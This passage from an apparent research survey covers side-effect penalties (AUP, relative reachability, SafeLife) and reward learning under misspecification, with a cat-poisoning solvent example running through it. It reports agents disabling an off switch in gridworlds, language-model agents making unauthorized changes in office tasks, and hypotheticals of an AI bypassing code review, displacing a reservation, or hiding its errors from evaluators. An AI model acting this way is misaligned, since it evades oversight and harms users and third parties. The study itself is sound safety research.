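Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces reachability with the ability to earn other rewards. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, reason that breaking a vase interferes with every goal involving vases, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the one its designer should have specified. She supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect from the *i*-th function after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

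$$R_{AUP}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The auxiliary functions can be random. In the solvent example, each might assign every state a random number between 0 and 1. If the discount factor is close to 1, *Q*ᵢ is roughly proportional to the highest number assigned to any state the robot can still reach, and the constant of proportionality cancels out.

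| | Clean, healthy | Dirty, healthy | Clean, poisoned | Dirty, poisoned | Best after doing nothing | Best after solvent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Function 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The changes add up to 0.4 + 0 = 0.4, and dividing by 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 gives 0.25. Solvent is worth 0.9 − 0.25λ, while soap is still worth 0.7, so the robot uses soap if λ is above 0.8. At λ = 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, it would still use solvent.

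Function 2 misses the poisoning because its highest number belongs to a state in which the cat is poisoned. Each random function has an even chance of missing it, so the chance that five functions all miss it is 1 in 32. Turner and colleagues found that five random functions were enough to prevent the side effect in one of their simulated worlds.

This is good evidence that an impact measure doesn't need a carefully chosen list of features. A random function over complete states depends on every feature they contain, including those the designer never singled out. But if the state records only the floor, each function assigns values to only two states, and the robot can still reach both after using solvent. The penalty would then be 0 no matter how many random functions were used.

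AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that hides from its off switch keeps abilities it would otherwise lose, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also discourage desirable changes.

### Which baseline to use

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but using it penalizes the agent even for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a small restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Once the person eats the sushi, states in which it is intact are unreachable, so the agent takes it off the belt to avoid the penalty. The researchers call this behavior interference.

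The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. It removes the reason to take the sushi but can give the agent a reason to undo what it was rewarded for. Suppose an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to reduce its penalty.

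A stepwise inaction baseline compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. An agent that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt is penalized once for the rescue and has no reason to undo it. This baseline can miss delayed effects, since a vase placed on the belt is still intact one step later. The agent therefore has to simulate what happens if it acts and then does nothing for a while, and compare that with what happens if it skips the action too. If fumes take three days to harm a cat, a one-day simulation will miss the harm.

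Simulating further ahead doesn't solve every case. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) describes an agent that has to open a door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will break a vase. The agent receives a penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the new baseline, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

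Their alternative rewards the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. Each task is to reach some state, and the extra reward is

$$r_{aux}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s)$$

where *F*(*i*) is the probability of task *i*, *V*ᵢ\* is the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps the task would take, and *D*(*s*) is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before that. If the four states in the solvent example are equally likely tasks, solvent leaves only half of them achievable.

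In this basic form, the agent would still take the sushi to keep sushi tasks achievable. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add a reference agent that has done nothing since the start, and give the reward for a future task only when both agents have completed it. In a deterministic world, if the agent needs *n* steps and the reference agent needs *n*′, the task is worth γ^max(*n*, *n*′). Once the person has eaten the sushi in the reference world, *n*′ is infinite, so saving the sushi earns nothing. They prove that in deterministic worlds no policy earns more of this extra reward than doing nothing, which rules out interference. The comparison also gives the agent a reason to close the door.

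In deterministic worlds, the 2020 method gives an agent the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline. With discounting, it should therefore also give the agent a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

### Experiments in gridworlds

Most of the tests use gridworlds, in which an agent moves between the squares of a small board. The agent sees its reward but not its score, which also counts the side effect. In the 2018 experiments, relative reachability and AUP with the stepwise baseline did well in all three main worlds. The older penalty, based on returning to the baseline, let the agent push a box into a corner whichever baseline the penalty used.

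Turner and colleagues compared methods in five worlds:

| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | fails | passes | passes |
| Bumping into a person | fails | passes | passes |
| Disabling the off switch | fails | fails | passes |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | passes | fails | passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | passes | passes | passes |

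These results are weaker evidence for AUP than they seem. The version of relative reachability in the table used the inaction baseline and penalized only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with AUP's design choices. The successful AUP agent also planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version without a model disabled the off switch because it compared acting with doing nothing over only a single step, which made the penalty too small.

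The 2020 experiments compared exact calculation of the future-task reward with a neural network that estimates it. The figures are averages per episode:

| World | No extra reward | Exact future tasks | Estimated future tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi (interference) | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Puzzle with two boxes | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Puzzle with three boxes | 3 | ran out of memory | 1.04 |

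Without the reference agent, the estimated version interfered with the sushi 0.64 times per episode instead of 0.05. The network made larger problems manageable, but it failed to prevent about a third of the side effects in the hardest puzzle.

The method for choosing the penalty's weight matters when a harm is unknown. In 2018, the researchers tried eight values of β in each world and kept the one with the best hidden score, which a designer unaware of the harm would not have. In 2020, they chose the highest weight that still let the agent complete its task (or, for the network, earn at least 90 percent of the reward). A designer could follow that rule without knowing about the cat, as long as she accepted soap's lower success rate as completing the task.

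### SafeLife

Each of these gridworlds tests for one kind of side effect, which its designers chose in advance. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) designed *SafeLife 1.0* to include many more opportunities for harm. It generates boards of cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. A small disturbance can therefore destroy patterns far away. The agent earns three points for each living cell it adds in a blue area and one for each red cell it removes, but nothing for preserving green ones. The side-effect score compares the green cells after the agent's run with those after a run without the agent, averaging over 1,000 later states in each case. Wainwright and Eckersley would consider it cheating to train the agent with a specific penalty for disturbing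 green cells.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP on these boards, which have billions of possible states. They used a single auxiliary reward. The agent first acted at random while a program collected 100,000 views of the board and learned to compress each view into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to maximize it, then trained on the real task with the AUP penalty. The comparison is with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without a penalty:

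| Task | AUP's side effects relative to PPO's | AUP's reward relative to PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Add cells, easy boards | 28% | higher |
| Add cells, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Add cells, with random growth | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar |

These are substantial reductions for a method that never identifies green cells as valuable. The best result came from the one task on which the team had tuned the method's settings, and the agents faced the same boards in testing as in training. A cruder penalty on every changed cell caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and fourth tasks, where little changed unless the agent changed it. With random growth, that penalty usually left the agent with no reward. Turner and colleagues had expected four or eight auxiliary rewards to improve the results, based on earlier gridworld experiments, but they did not.

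The agent could see the green cells within a window of 25 by 25 squares, so SafeLife tests whether it spares things that it can see but its reward doesn't count. Turner and colleagues say that AUP still needs testing in worlds that an agent can only partly observe. Compressing a view into one number might also leave out a cat asleep in the corner, because the number has to capture the main differences between views and the cat may account for very little of them.

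Turner later called it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, in a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. On this view, training with an AUP penalty shapes an agent's behaviour but doesn't necessarily make it aim to preserve options, so good results on familiar boards are weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones.

### Predicting what inaction would do

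All these penalties require a definition of doing nothing, which can be hard to give. Krakovna and colleagues mention an agent driving along a winding road. Doing nothing for a moment leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car carries no penalty compared with this baseline. Similarly, if the cleaning robot is holding an open bottle of solvent, the cat is poisoned in the baseline too, so leaving the bottle open carries no penalty.

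The agent also has to predict what would happen if it did nothing. The 2018 experiments used a perfect simulator. The 2020 agents learned from their own experience of doing nothing, and assumed that nothing would change in states where they had never tried it. A robot's model might include the cat but not the effect of fumes on it. The robot would then predict a healthy cat both with and without solvent, and the penalty would again be 0. It could learn the effect from experience only by poisoning some cats. Gridworld agents have thousands of episodes in which to break things, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AUP agents can still make serious mistakes during training.

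These methods protect the agent's own options. *Be Considerate* (2021) notes that the future-task reward depends on the agent's own ability to complete the tasks, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) says the same of AUP. Suppose the fumes keep the family out of the kitchen for a day. A robot that doesn't breathe can still do everything there that it could before, so it may register no loss.

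Newer work keeps many of these elements. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline and penalizes actions that look worse than inaction. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines a side effect as a change, compared with doing nothing, that the agent can't freely undo. It counts only changes to designated parts of the outside world, such as ledgers and databases, so someone still has to decide which parts matter.

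### Tests with language-model agents

According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly examined the side effects of language-model agents in evaluations rather than in training. *RLVP* (2026) did train such agents, with penalties for breaking rules such as reading a record before changing it. On simulated administration and customer-service tasks, the trained agents broke no rules in nearly all episodes, and their success rate remained high. But people had to write these rules in advance.

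Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP itself. They replace the auxiliary rewards with scores *q*ᵢ from several overseers, which can be smaller language models. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

$$U(s,a)-\lambda\sum_i|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)|$$

where *U* is the agent's own estimate of the action's value and *a*₀ is a safe baseline action. After each step, λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the observed loss, α is the loss rate that the user will tolerate and η is a step size. If η and α are both 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and each clean step lowers it by 0.01. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss eventually falls to α or below, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

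One test of the penalty used text adventures that score 13 kinds of unethical behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 judged its options for harm, honesty and other qualities. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, the violation rate was 21.5 percent without the penalty and 10.9 percent with the penalty and a target of 10 percent. The average reward fell from 54 to 49, compared with 35 for always choosing the safest action. In a separate test on programming tasks, the penalty also kept violations close to the targets.

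This version of AUP needs no simulator, and its overseers can use information that its designer lacks. A language model trained on text about solvent fumes might score using solvent very differently from doing nothing, even if nobody in the household has heard of the danger. But λ depends on losses that someone has defined and observed. If the household records only dirty floors, each success with solvent lowers λ and reduces the weight of the overseer's warning, until somebody records the harm to the cat. Overman and Bayati say that the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

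Another approach is to list what an agent may do and count everything else as a side effect. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer may send the reply but may not also comment on a linked ticket. The paper covers eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. The agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate ranged from 5.5 to 25.9 percent across models. Requiring confirmation reduced unauthorized changes by 52 to 71 percent in the three models tested this way, but lowered task completion by 13 to 17 percentage points.

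Unlike a list of known harms, a list of permitted changes can catch an action that nobody thought to forbid. However, *Task Success Is Not Enough* measures whether an agent had permission, not what its actions led to. If a household asked its robot to clean the floor with solvent and the solvent poisoned the cat, the poisoning would not count as a side effect.

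## Simulations and user studies of reward learning

Side-effect penalties add a general term to a designer's reward. In reward learning, the robot instead tries to infer what the reward should have been from evidence such as demonstrations, corrections or comparisons. It can recover a preference that the designer forgot to state, but only if some reward function in its hypothesis space expresses that preference. Researchers have tested what happens when no such function exists in the space, using simulations, a real robot arm and a few dozen volunteers.

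### The stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat even a written reward function as mere evidence of what its designer wants. It is evidence only about the environment she had in mind when she wrote it. In their model, the reward for a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum of its features, φ(ξ). If the true weights are *w*, the probability that she writes down the weights *w̃* after considering the training environment *M̃* is

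$$P(\tilde w\mid w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^\top\phi(\xi)\mid \xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

The expectation is the true value of what a robot with reward *w̃* would do in training, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible *w*. Calculating this exactly requires planning a robot's behaviour for every reward she might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore either sample some of those rewards or treat the written reward as β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in training.

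Suppose the designer of the cleaning robot tested it only in homes without pets. The robot has a feature for "cat poisoned", but her reward doesn't include it. Weights of −10, 0 and 10 on this feature would all have led to the same behaviour in her tests, so her reward is no evidence for one over another. If the three were equally likely beforehand, they still are. In a home where solvent is certain to poison the cat, using solvent is worth −9.1, 0.9 or 10.9, depending on the weight.

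Solvent's average reward across the plausible reward functions is 0.9, so a robot that maximizes expected reward would still choose it over soap, which is worth 0.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst of the plausible reward functions, which makes solvent worth −9.1. In an empty garage the feature is 0, so its weight doesn't matter and the robot keeps using solvent.

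Worst-case planning needs a reference point. If the features are shifted so that one action scores zero under every reward function, the robot takes that action unless another is better under all of them. In preliminary tests, the best reference point was the average behaviour in the training environment, probably because the test environments were so similar to the training one.

The inference also assumes that the designer roughly understood the consequences of the behaviour she rewarded. If one of her test homes had a cat, and the robot's sensors recorded a poisoning she never noticed, a weight of −10 would make her reward look like a very poor choice, so the robot would infer that she probably doesn't mind the poisoning.

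### Why the robot avoided lava

The experiments took place in Lavaland, a gridworld where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The designer's training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps had 5 percent lava, which her reward didn't mention. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often the robot entered lava in four versions:

| Basis of the stated reward | How lava appears | Inverse reward design |
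|---|---|---|
| A detector for each terrain, including lava | The lava detector turns on for the first time | Avoids lava reliably |
| Two sensors that agreed in training | One sensor reads grass and the other reads target | Prefers the target on which both agree |
| 50 raw measurements | A new pattern of measurements | Does about as well as with detectors |
| A classifier for grass, dirt and target | One of the three known terrains | Does much worse |

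The third version is the most impressive because the robot had no lava detector. Lava still produced a different pattern of measurements from the other terrains. The training map did not determine the weights for this pattern, so some plausible reward functions gave lava a low score and the robot avoided it. If lava had produced the same measurements as dirt, every reward function would have scored them equally, and worst-case planning would not have helped.

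The fourth version comes close to this. Its classifier had to label each lava square as grass, dirt or target, and a robot that took the reward literally would head for any lava labelled as target. Inverse reward design also performed worse, because it had to fit a linear function of the raw measurements to behaviour planned from those labels. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that if the features were only the red, green and blue values of each terrain's colour, a weighted sum of them probably could not represent the true reward well.

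The robot's caution would also make it avoid good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. One suggestion is that it ask the designer about such cases. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the true reward functions under consideration can differ from those the designer can write down. This lets the robot consider preferences the designer cannot state, but someone still has to supply a prior over them.

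### Corrections that the robot cannot explain

A person can also correct a robot by pushing its arm. In a common method, the robot works out the trajectory that the push seems to ask for, ξ_H, and compares its features with those of the planned trajectory, ξ_R. If θ is the robot's weights on features that it treats as costs, and α is a step size, the new weights are

$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

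Φ is the total of each feature along a trajectory. The rule assumes the person was trying to change one of these features. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a woman who pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also changes the arm's height, so the robot learns to move closer to the table.

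The cleaning robot could make the same mistake. Suppose its arm is reaching for the solvent when the owner, who knows about the fumes, pushes it away from the bottle. Speed is the only feature whose weight the robot can adjust, and the push lowers the average speed from 1 to 0.8. With α = 1 and an initial weight of 0, the new weight is 0 − (0.8 − 1) = 0.2. The robot now penalizes speed, so it reaches for the solvent more slowly.

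Bobu and colleagues' remedy relies on the idea that people don't waste effort. If the owner had only wanted a slower arm, she could have pushed gently against its motion. The robot calculates the smallest push *u*\* that would have changed its known features by the same amount as the actual push *u*, and estimates

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

where *k* is the number of dimensions of the push, here 7 for an arm with seven joints. A high value means that the known features explain the push well. If the owner's push has a squared size of 25 and the smallest sufficient push has a squared size of 1, the estimate is 7/48, or about 0.15. A push of 1.2 would give 17.5.

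Using recorded pushes whose purpose the researchers knew, the robot converts this estimate into a probability that the correction concerned something its model includes. The lower the probability, the smaller the update. If the owner's push had a tenth of its usual effect, the weight on speed would rise to 0.02 instead of 0.2.

This prevents a false lesson about speed, but the robot still hasn't learned anything about solvent and goes back to reaching for the bottle. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) suggest that a robot with low confidence could either dismiss the correction or stop and ask for clarification. Dismissing it may be reasonable when someone bumps the arm by accident. Stopping is much better for the cat, and so is continuing to obey orders that the robot's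 features can't explain, as Milli and colleagues' robot does.

### Tests with a robot arm

The 2020 paper extends the method to full demonstrations. Twelve people guided a real robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered nine levels of confidence, from 0.01 to 100, and 19 combinations of three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop.

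When the volunteers tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right combination. The robot had no feature for the distance between the cup and the volunteers' bodies, and when they tried to keep the cup away from themselves, it spread its belief over all 19 combinations at the lowest confidence levels.

Two other tests went less well, because the robot's confidence did not reliably show whether it had the right feature. In the first, it had no feature for distance from the person's body. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the body also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that the laptop was what mattered. In the second, people were asked to keep the cup close to the table, which the robot did have a feature for. They lowered the cup gradually, whereas the optimal path went straight down, so the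 robot was unsure when it saw only one demonstration. All 12 together were enough to identify the feature.

Twelve more people each gave the arm one correction. Bobu and colleagues then analysed these corrections with different features removed from the robot's model. Confidence was significantly higher when the model included the relevant feature (*p* = 0.0017).

In the main user study, which both papers report, 12 participants corrected the arm while it was learning. It either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and in half of the tasks it lacked the feature that they were trying to correct:

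| Measure | New method compared with the ordinary update |
|---|---|
| Distance from the desired behaviour, feature missing | Significantly smaller (*p* = 0.001) |
| Distance from the desired behaviour, feature present | No significant difference (*p* = 0.9991) |
| Participants' ratings of unintended learning | Significantly better (*p* = 0.0046) |
| Participants' ratings of task completion | No significant difference (*p* = 0.348) |
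| Participants' ratings of the robot's understanding | No significant difference (*p* = 0.46) |

This is good evidence that the method reduces harmful misunderstandings without slowing useful learning. The results in the last two rows are expected, because the robot had no way to learn the missing preference. The participants also knew exactly what they wanted, because the researchers had shown them the desired path. An owner who has never heard of solvent fumes would not push the arm away from the bottle.

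Bobu and colleagues think the method's biggest limitation is that a robot may explain a correction well with the wrong hypothesis. This becomes more likely as the hypothesis space grows, because a flexible enough model can explain almost any single correction. Detecting the error then takes more data, and more varied data. The method also can't tell a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people give corrections.

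### Teaching a missing feature

A robot that detects that a feature is missing could ask a person about it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) have the robot request "feature traces" when its confidence falls below a threshold. To give a trace, the person moves the arm from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. For example, she might start with the arm directly above a laptop and move it outwards until she is comfortable with the distance.

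A neural network learns a value φ(*s*) between 0 and 1 for each state. The probability that state *s* has more of the feature than state *s*′ is

$$P(s>s')=\frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)}+e^{\phi(s')}}$$

Because the feature should weaken along a trace, each pair of states in the trace is a training example. A trace of 39 states, the average length in one experiment, gives 39 × 38/2 = 741 comparisons, so ten traces are enough to train a small network. The robot then uses the correction it originally couldn't explain to set the new feature's weight.

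The owner could start with the cleaning robot's arm at the solvent bottle and move the arm away several times. The robot would learn to avoid the bottle, which would protect the cat, but it wouldn't learn why and might also avoid solvent in the garage.

Bobu and colleagues compared the method with one that learns a reward from demonstrations of the whole task. Their method came closer to the true reward in all three tasks, although the other method received more data. They then asked 12 people to teach three features in a simulator, with ten traces each. The resulting features were much closer to those taught by experts than to random ones, and rewards built from them were still better than rewards learned from experts' demonstrations.

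All participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues say they still need to test features that people know only implicitly, and that people may not know how to demonstrate abstract features such as comfort.

The missing feature also has to be a function of what the robot already records. In these experiments, the robot recorded the positions of its joints and nearby objects, and the orientation of its hand. The network learned poorly from positions and orientations together because of accidental correlations, so the researchers trained it on one or the other. Someone therefore had to know roughly what the missing feature was about. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to robots that don't wait for a correction. People teach each feature separately, then teach the robot how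 to combine them.

When a person corrects a robot by moving its arm, it may still be unclear which object matters. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the edge of the table and lengthens its path. They propose replaying the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable. Because the robot's motion doesn't change, only the objects the person moved can explain the correction.

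In one test, a cup stood next to the laptop, and no model could tell from corrections to the arm whether the robot should avoid the laptop or the cup. When the laptop was moved instead of the arm, one of the new models learned roughly the right area to avoid. In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The 2020 method learned the same rule for open and closed cups because its input doesn't include whether a cup is open.

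An owner who knew about the fumes could use this method to show the robot that it may use solvent in the garage once the cat is in another room. However, Ngui and colleagues produced all the examples themselves and specified attributes such as "open", "fragile" and "hot" by hand, so they haven't yet shown that ordinary users can teach this way.

### Options that the person overlooked

Besides having gaps in its model of what people want, a robot may be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who notices only an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper, larger pack will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

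The mistake enters through the robot's estimate of how likely her choice was. If the robot believes that the person chose *c* from the set *C*, it updates its probability for the reward parameters θ by

$$P(\theta\mid c,C)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\,r_\theta(c))}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp(\beta\,r_\theta(c'))}\;P(\theta)$$

The fraction is the probability that she would choose *c* from *C* if θ were correct. Its denominator covers every option in *C*, so any option the robot wrongly adds counts as one she rejected.

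Freedman and colleagues simulated five kinds of error in four gridworlds with lava. They measured regret, which is how much less true reward the robot got than a robot that knew the person's actual options. Negative regret means the error helped.

| Robot's list compared with the person's | Did the person consider the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter | Yes | 0.04 |
| Longer | Yes | −0.04 |
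| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Longer | No | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 for every kind of error, so most errors did not make the robot's behaviour worse. The first two rows are mirror images because exchanging the two lists turns one error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the person would pick the same option from either list, and each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse, the expected regret is zero. This result relies on errors cancelling out on average, so it provides little reassurance about errors that all go in one direction.

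One case in the last row has a regret of 24.7, while the maximum in the row above is 1.6. The worst errors happen when the person picks the best of several bad options and the robot believes that all her alternatives were better. Suppose an owner has only two solvents and picks the less poisonous one. If the robot thinks she could have used soap or steam, and doesn't know about the more poisonous solvent, her choice looks like the most poisonous option, and the robot may infer that she likes fumes.

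Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, which makes this kind of error less likely. It also makes the person less likely to choose something that isn't on the list, though such a choice would at least reveal the problem and let the robot fall back on a safe default. But the robot can still go wrong by assuming that the person considered everything on the list. In a fifth gridworld, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed that she had also considered one that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The regret was 0.666.

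### When one reward cannot fit two models

The designer and the robot may also disagree about what actions do. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, prove that in some cases no reward function is both acceptable to the person and safe for the robot to maximize. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the person has them the wrong way round:

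| | What the person believes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Switch A | safe | unsafe |
| Switch B | unsafe | safe |

She will accept only a reward that makes switch A the best choice in her model, so a reward that made the robot press B would seem wrong to her. A robot that maximizes any reward she accepts presses A and reaches the unsafe state.

The example depends on how the reward is expressed. Rewards here are assigned to actions, and the robot can't act after it reaches an end state, so she can't reward the safe state itself. If she could, one reward would work in both models. The theorem therefore refutes the assumption that a shared reward must exist, but it doesn't show that disagreements about the world always rule one out.

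Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that the robot should look for the expectations behind the reward. An expectation limits how often the robot visits a set of states. For instance, it might require some visits to "clean floor" and none to "cat poisoned". The robot infers possible expectations from the person's model:

1. It lists the states that no optimal plan would visit in her model, since she may want it to avoid these.
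2. It lists the states that every optimal plan would visit, since she may want it to reach these.
3. It searches its own model for a plan that satisfies both lists.
4. If it finds none, it asks her about the states that cause the conflict, and tries again.

This approach suits a designer who left out a danger because she thought it impossible. If she believes that solvent is harmless, no plan in her model poisons the cat. The robot therefore treats a poisoned cat as something to avoid, although her reward doesn't include it. If the robot had to ask her, the question would make her aware of the danger.

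The method assumes that the robot knows her model and that each of its states corresponds to one of hers. If her model describes only the floor, "clean floor, poisoned cat" corresponds to "clean floor", which every good plan reaches. The robot would then have no reason to avoid poisoning the cat or to ask her about it.

In simulations on five kinds of grid, the method needed an average of 1.4 to 14.25 questions, depending on the kind and size of grid. A version of inverse reward design violated an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations. This comparison is weak evidence about the original inverse reward design, because Mechergui and Sreedharan left out its inference over reward functions. A program with access to the right answers replied to every question, so the simulations didn't test how well people would answer.

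### Reward models for language models

Companies that train language models often learn the reward from people's comparisons of responses. A neural network called the reward model scores each response, and training adjusts the scores to predict which response people will prefer. The usual formula for this prediction is the same as the one for feature traces, with scores in place of feature values.

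A reward model can score any text, so in principle its outcome space includes everything that words can describe. It scores a response that recommends solvent in a room with a cat even if nobody thought of that danger during training. But the score depends on features the network has learned, and the training comparisons may not determine how much a feature should count. If no comparison involved pets, a model that ignores them and one that subtracts 10 for endangering them fit the data equally well. Lavaland's designer left the same ambiguity, but an ordinary reward model gives a single score and doesn't indicate that a different score would have fit the data equally well.

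A designer could keep many reward models that fit the comparisons and give each response the lowest score that any of them assigns, as in inverse reward design. But neural networks are much more flexible than weighted sums of features, so for almost any unfamiliar response, some network that fits the data would assign a very low score. The system might therefore reject everything new.

A language model trained on a reward model with low average error can still learn to give harmful answers. Suppose that one in 10,000 cleaning answers recommends solvent near a cat, and that the reward model scores this answer at 0.9 instead of −9.1 but scores all the others correctly. Its average error is only 10/10,000 = 0.001. If recommending soap is worth 0.7, a language model trained to maximize the score will recommend solvent every time, which is 9.8 worse than recommending soap. A KL penalty makes this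 less likely, to a degree that depends on the penalty's strength.

*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* outlines a mathematical approach to such questions and includes a paper subtitled "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret". The agenda also explains why the numerical distance between two reward functions is a poor measure of their similarity. A model that scores solvent at 0.701 and soap at 0.700 is numerically very close to one with those scores reversed, but the two recommend opposite actions. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 1,000 changes the numbers enormously but leaves its recommendations the same. The agenda treats the effect of wrong assumptions about people as a crucial question, since every reward learning method makes such assumptions and some will be false.

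In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan (2024), who co-authored several of the robot studies above and also works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, described how language models have changed the problem. Dragan had once worried that a robot told to clean a room would destroy a house of cards because it had no information that people would mind. Language models contain this kind of knowledge, but Dragan now worries that developers have no reliable way to turn it into the goal that a system pursues, and instead train the system on a separately learned reward.

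In one of Dragan's hypothetical examples, an AI system writes changes to a company's software. Human reviewers approve changes that look good, so the reward model may learn to reward approval rather than changes that do what people want. The highest-reward action might then be to introduce a flaw that lets the system bypass review. In another example, a system asked to book a table at a full restaurant replaces someone else's reservation. The user sees only a successful booking and gives a thumbs up. The language model may be able to recognize the harm, but the feedback still rewards replacing the reservation.

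Besides these examples, which are not measurements, Dragan cites an experiment on a task where researchers knew the true reward. Training on human feedback made the system's mistakes harder for the evaluators to detect, so its ratings improved while its actual performance got worse.

One remedy is to ask the language model what people would want and use its answer as the reward. Dragan considers this promising but showed that the answers can be unreliable. Asked whether it would make people merely think they were happy if real improvements were too costly, a model answered no when it had to explain its answer and yes when limited to one word. A reward based on such answers would depend on the question's wording.

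## Observed behaviour of deployed language-model agents

In 2026, researchers and companies published records of language-model agents causing trouble on real computers and websites. An agent here is a language model connected to tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. Most of the incidents happened during tests or inside a company, but some of the agents could reach other people's systems, where outcomes nobody had listed could occur.

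An incident can be surprising without being evidence of unawareness. It helps to ask whether anyone could have listed the outcome beforehand, and whether the designer, the user or the model was unaware of it. An outcome that people foresaw but failed to prevent does not count as unawareness. An entry on the list also has to be specific enough to act on. "Something bad happens" includes the poisoned cat, but it would not have given the robot's designer a reason to prefer soap.

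### The agent that reset its email

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents access to email and a chat server, and almost unlimited control of their own virtual computers. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail.

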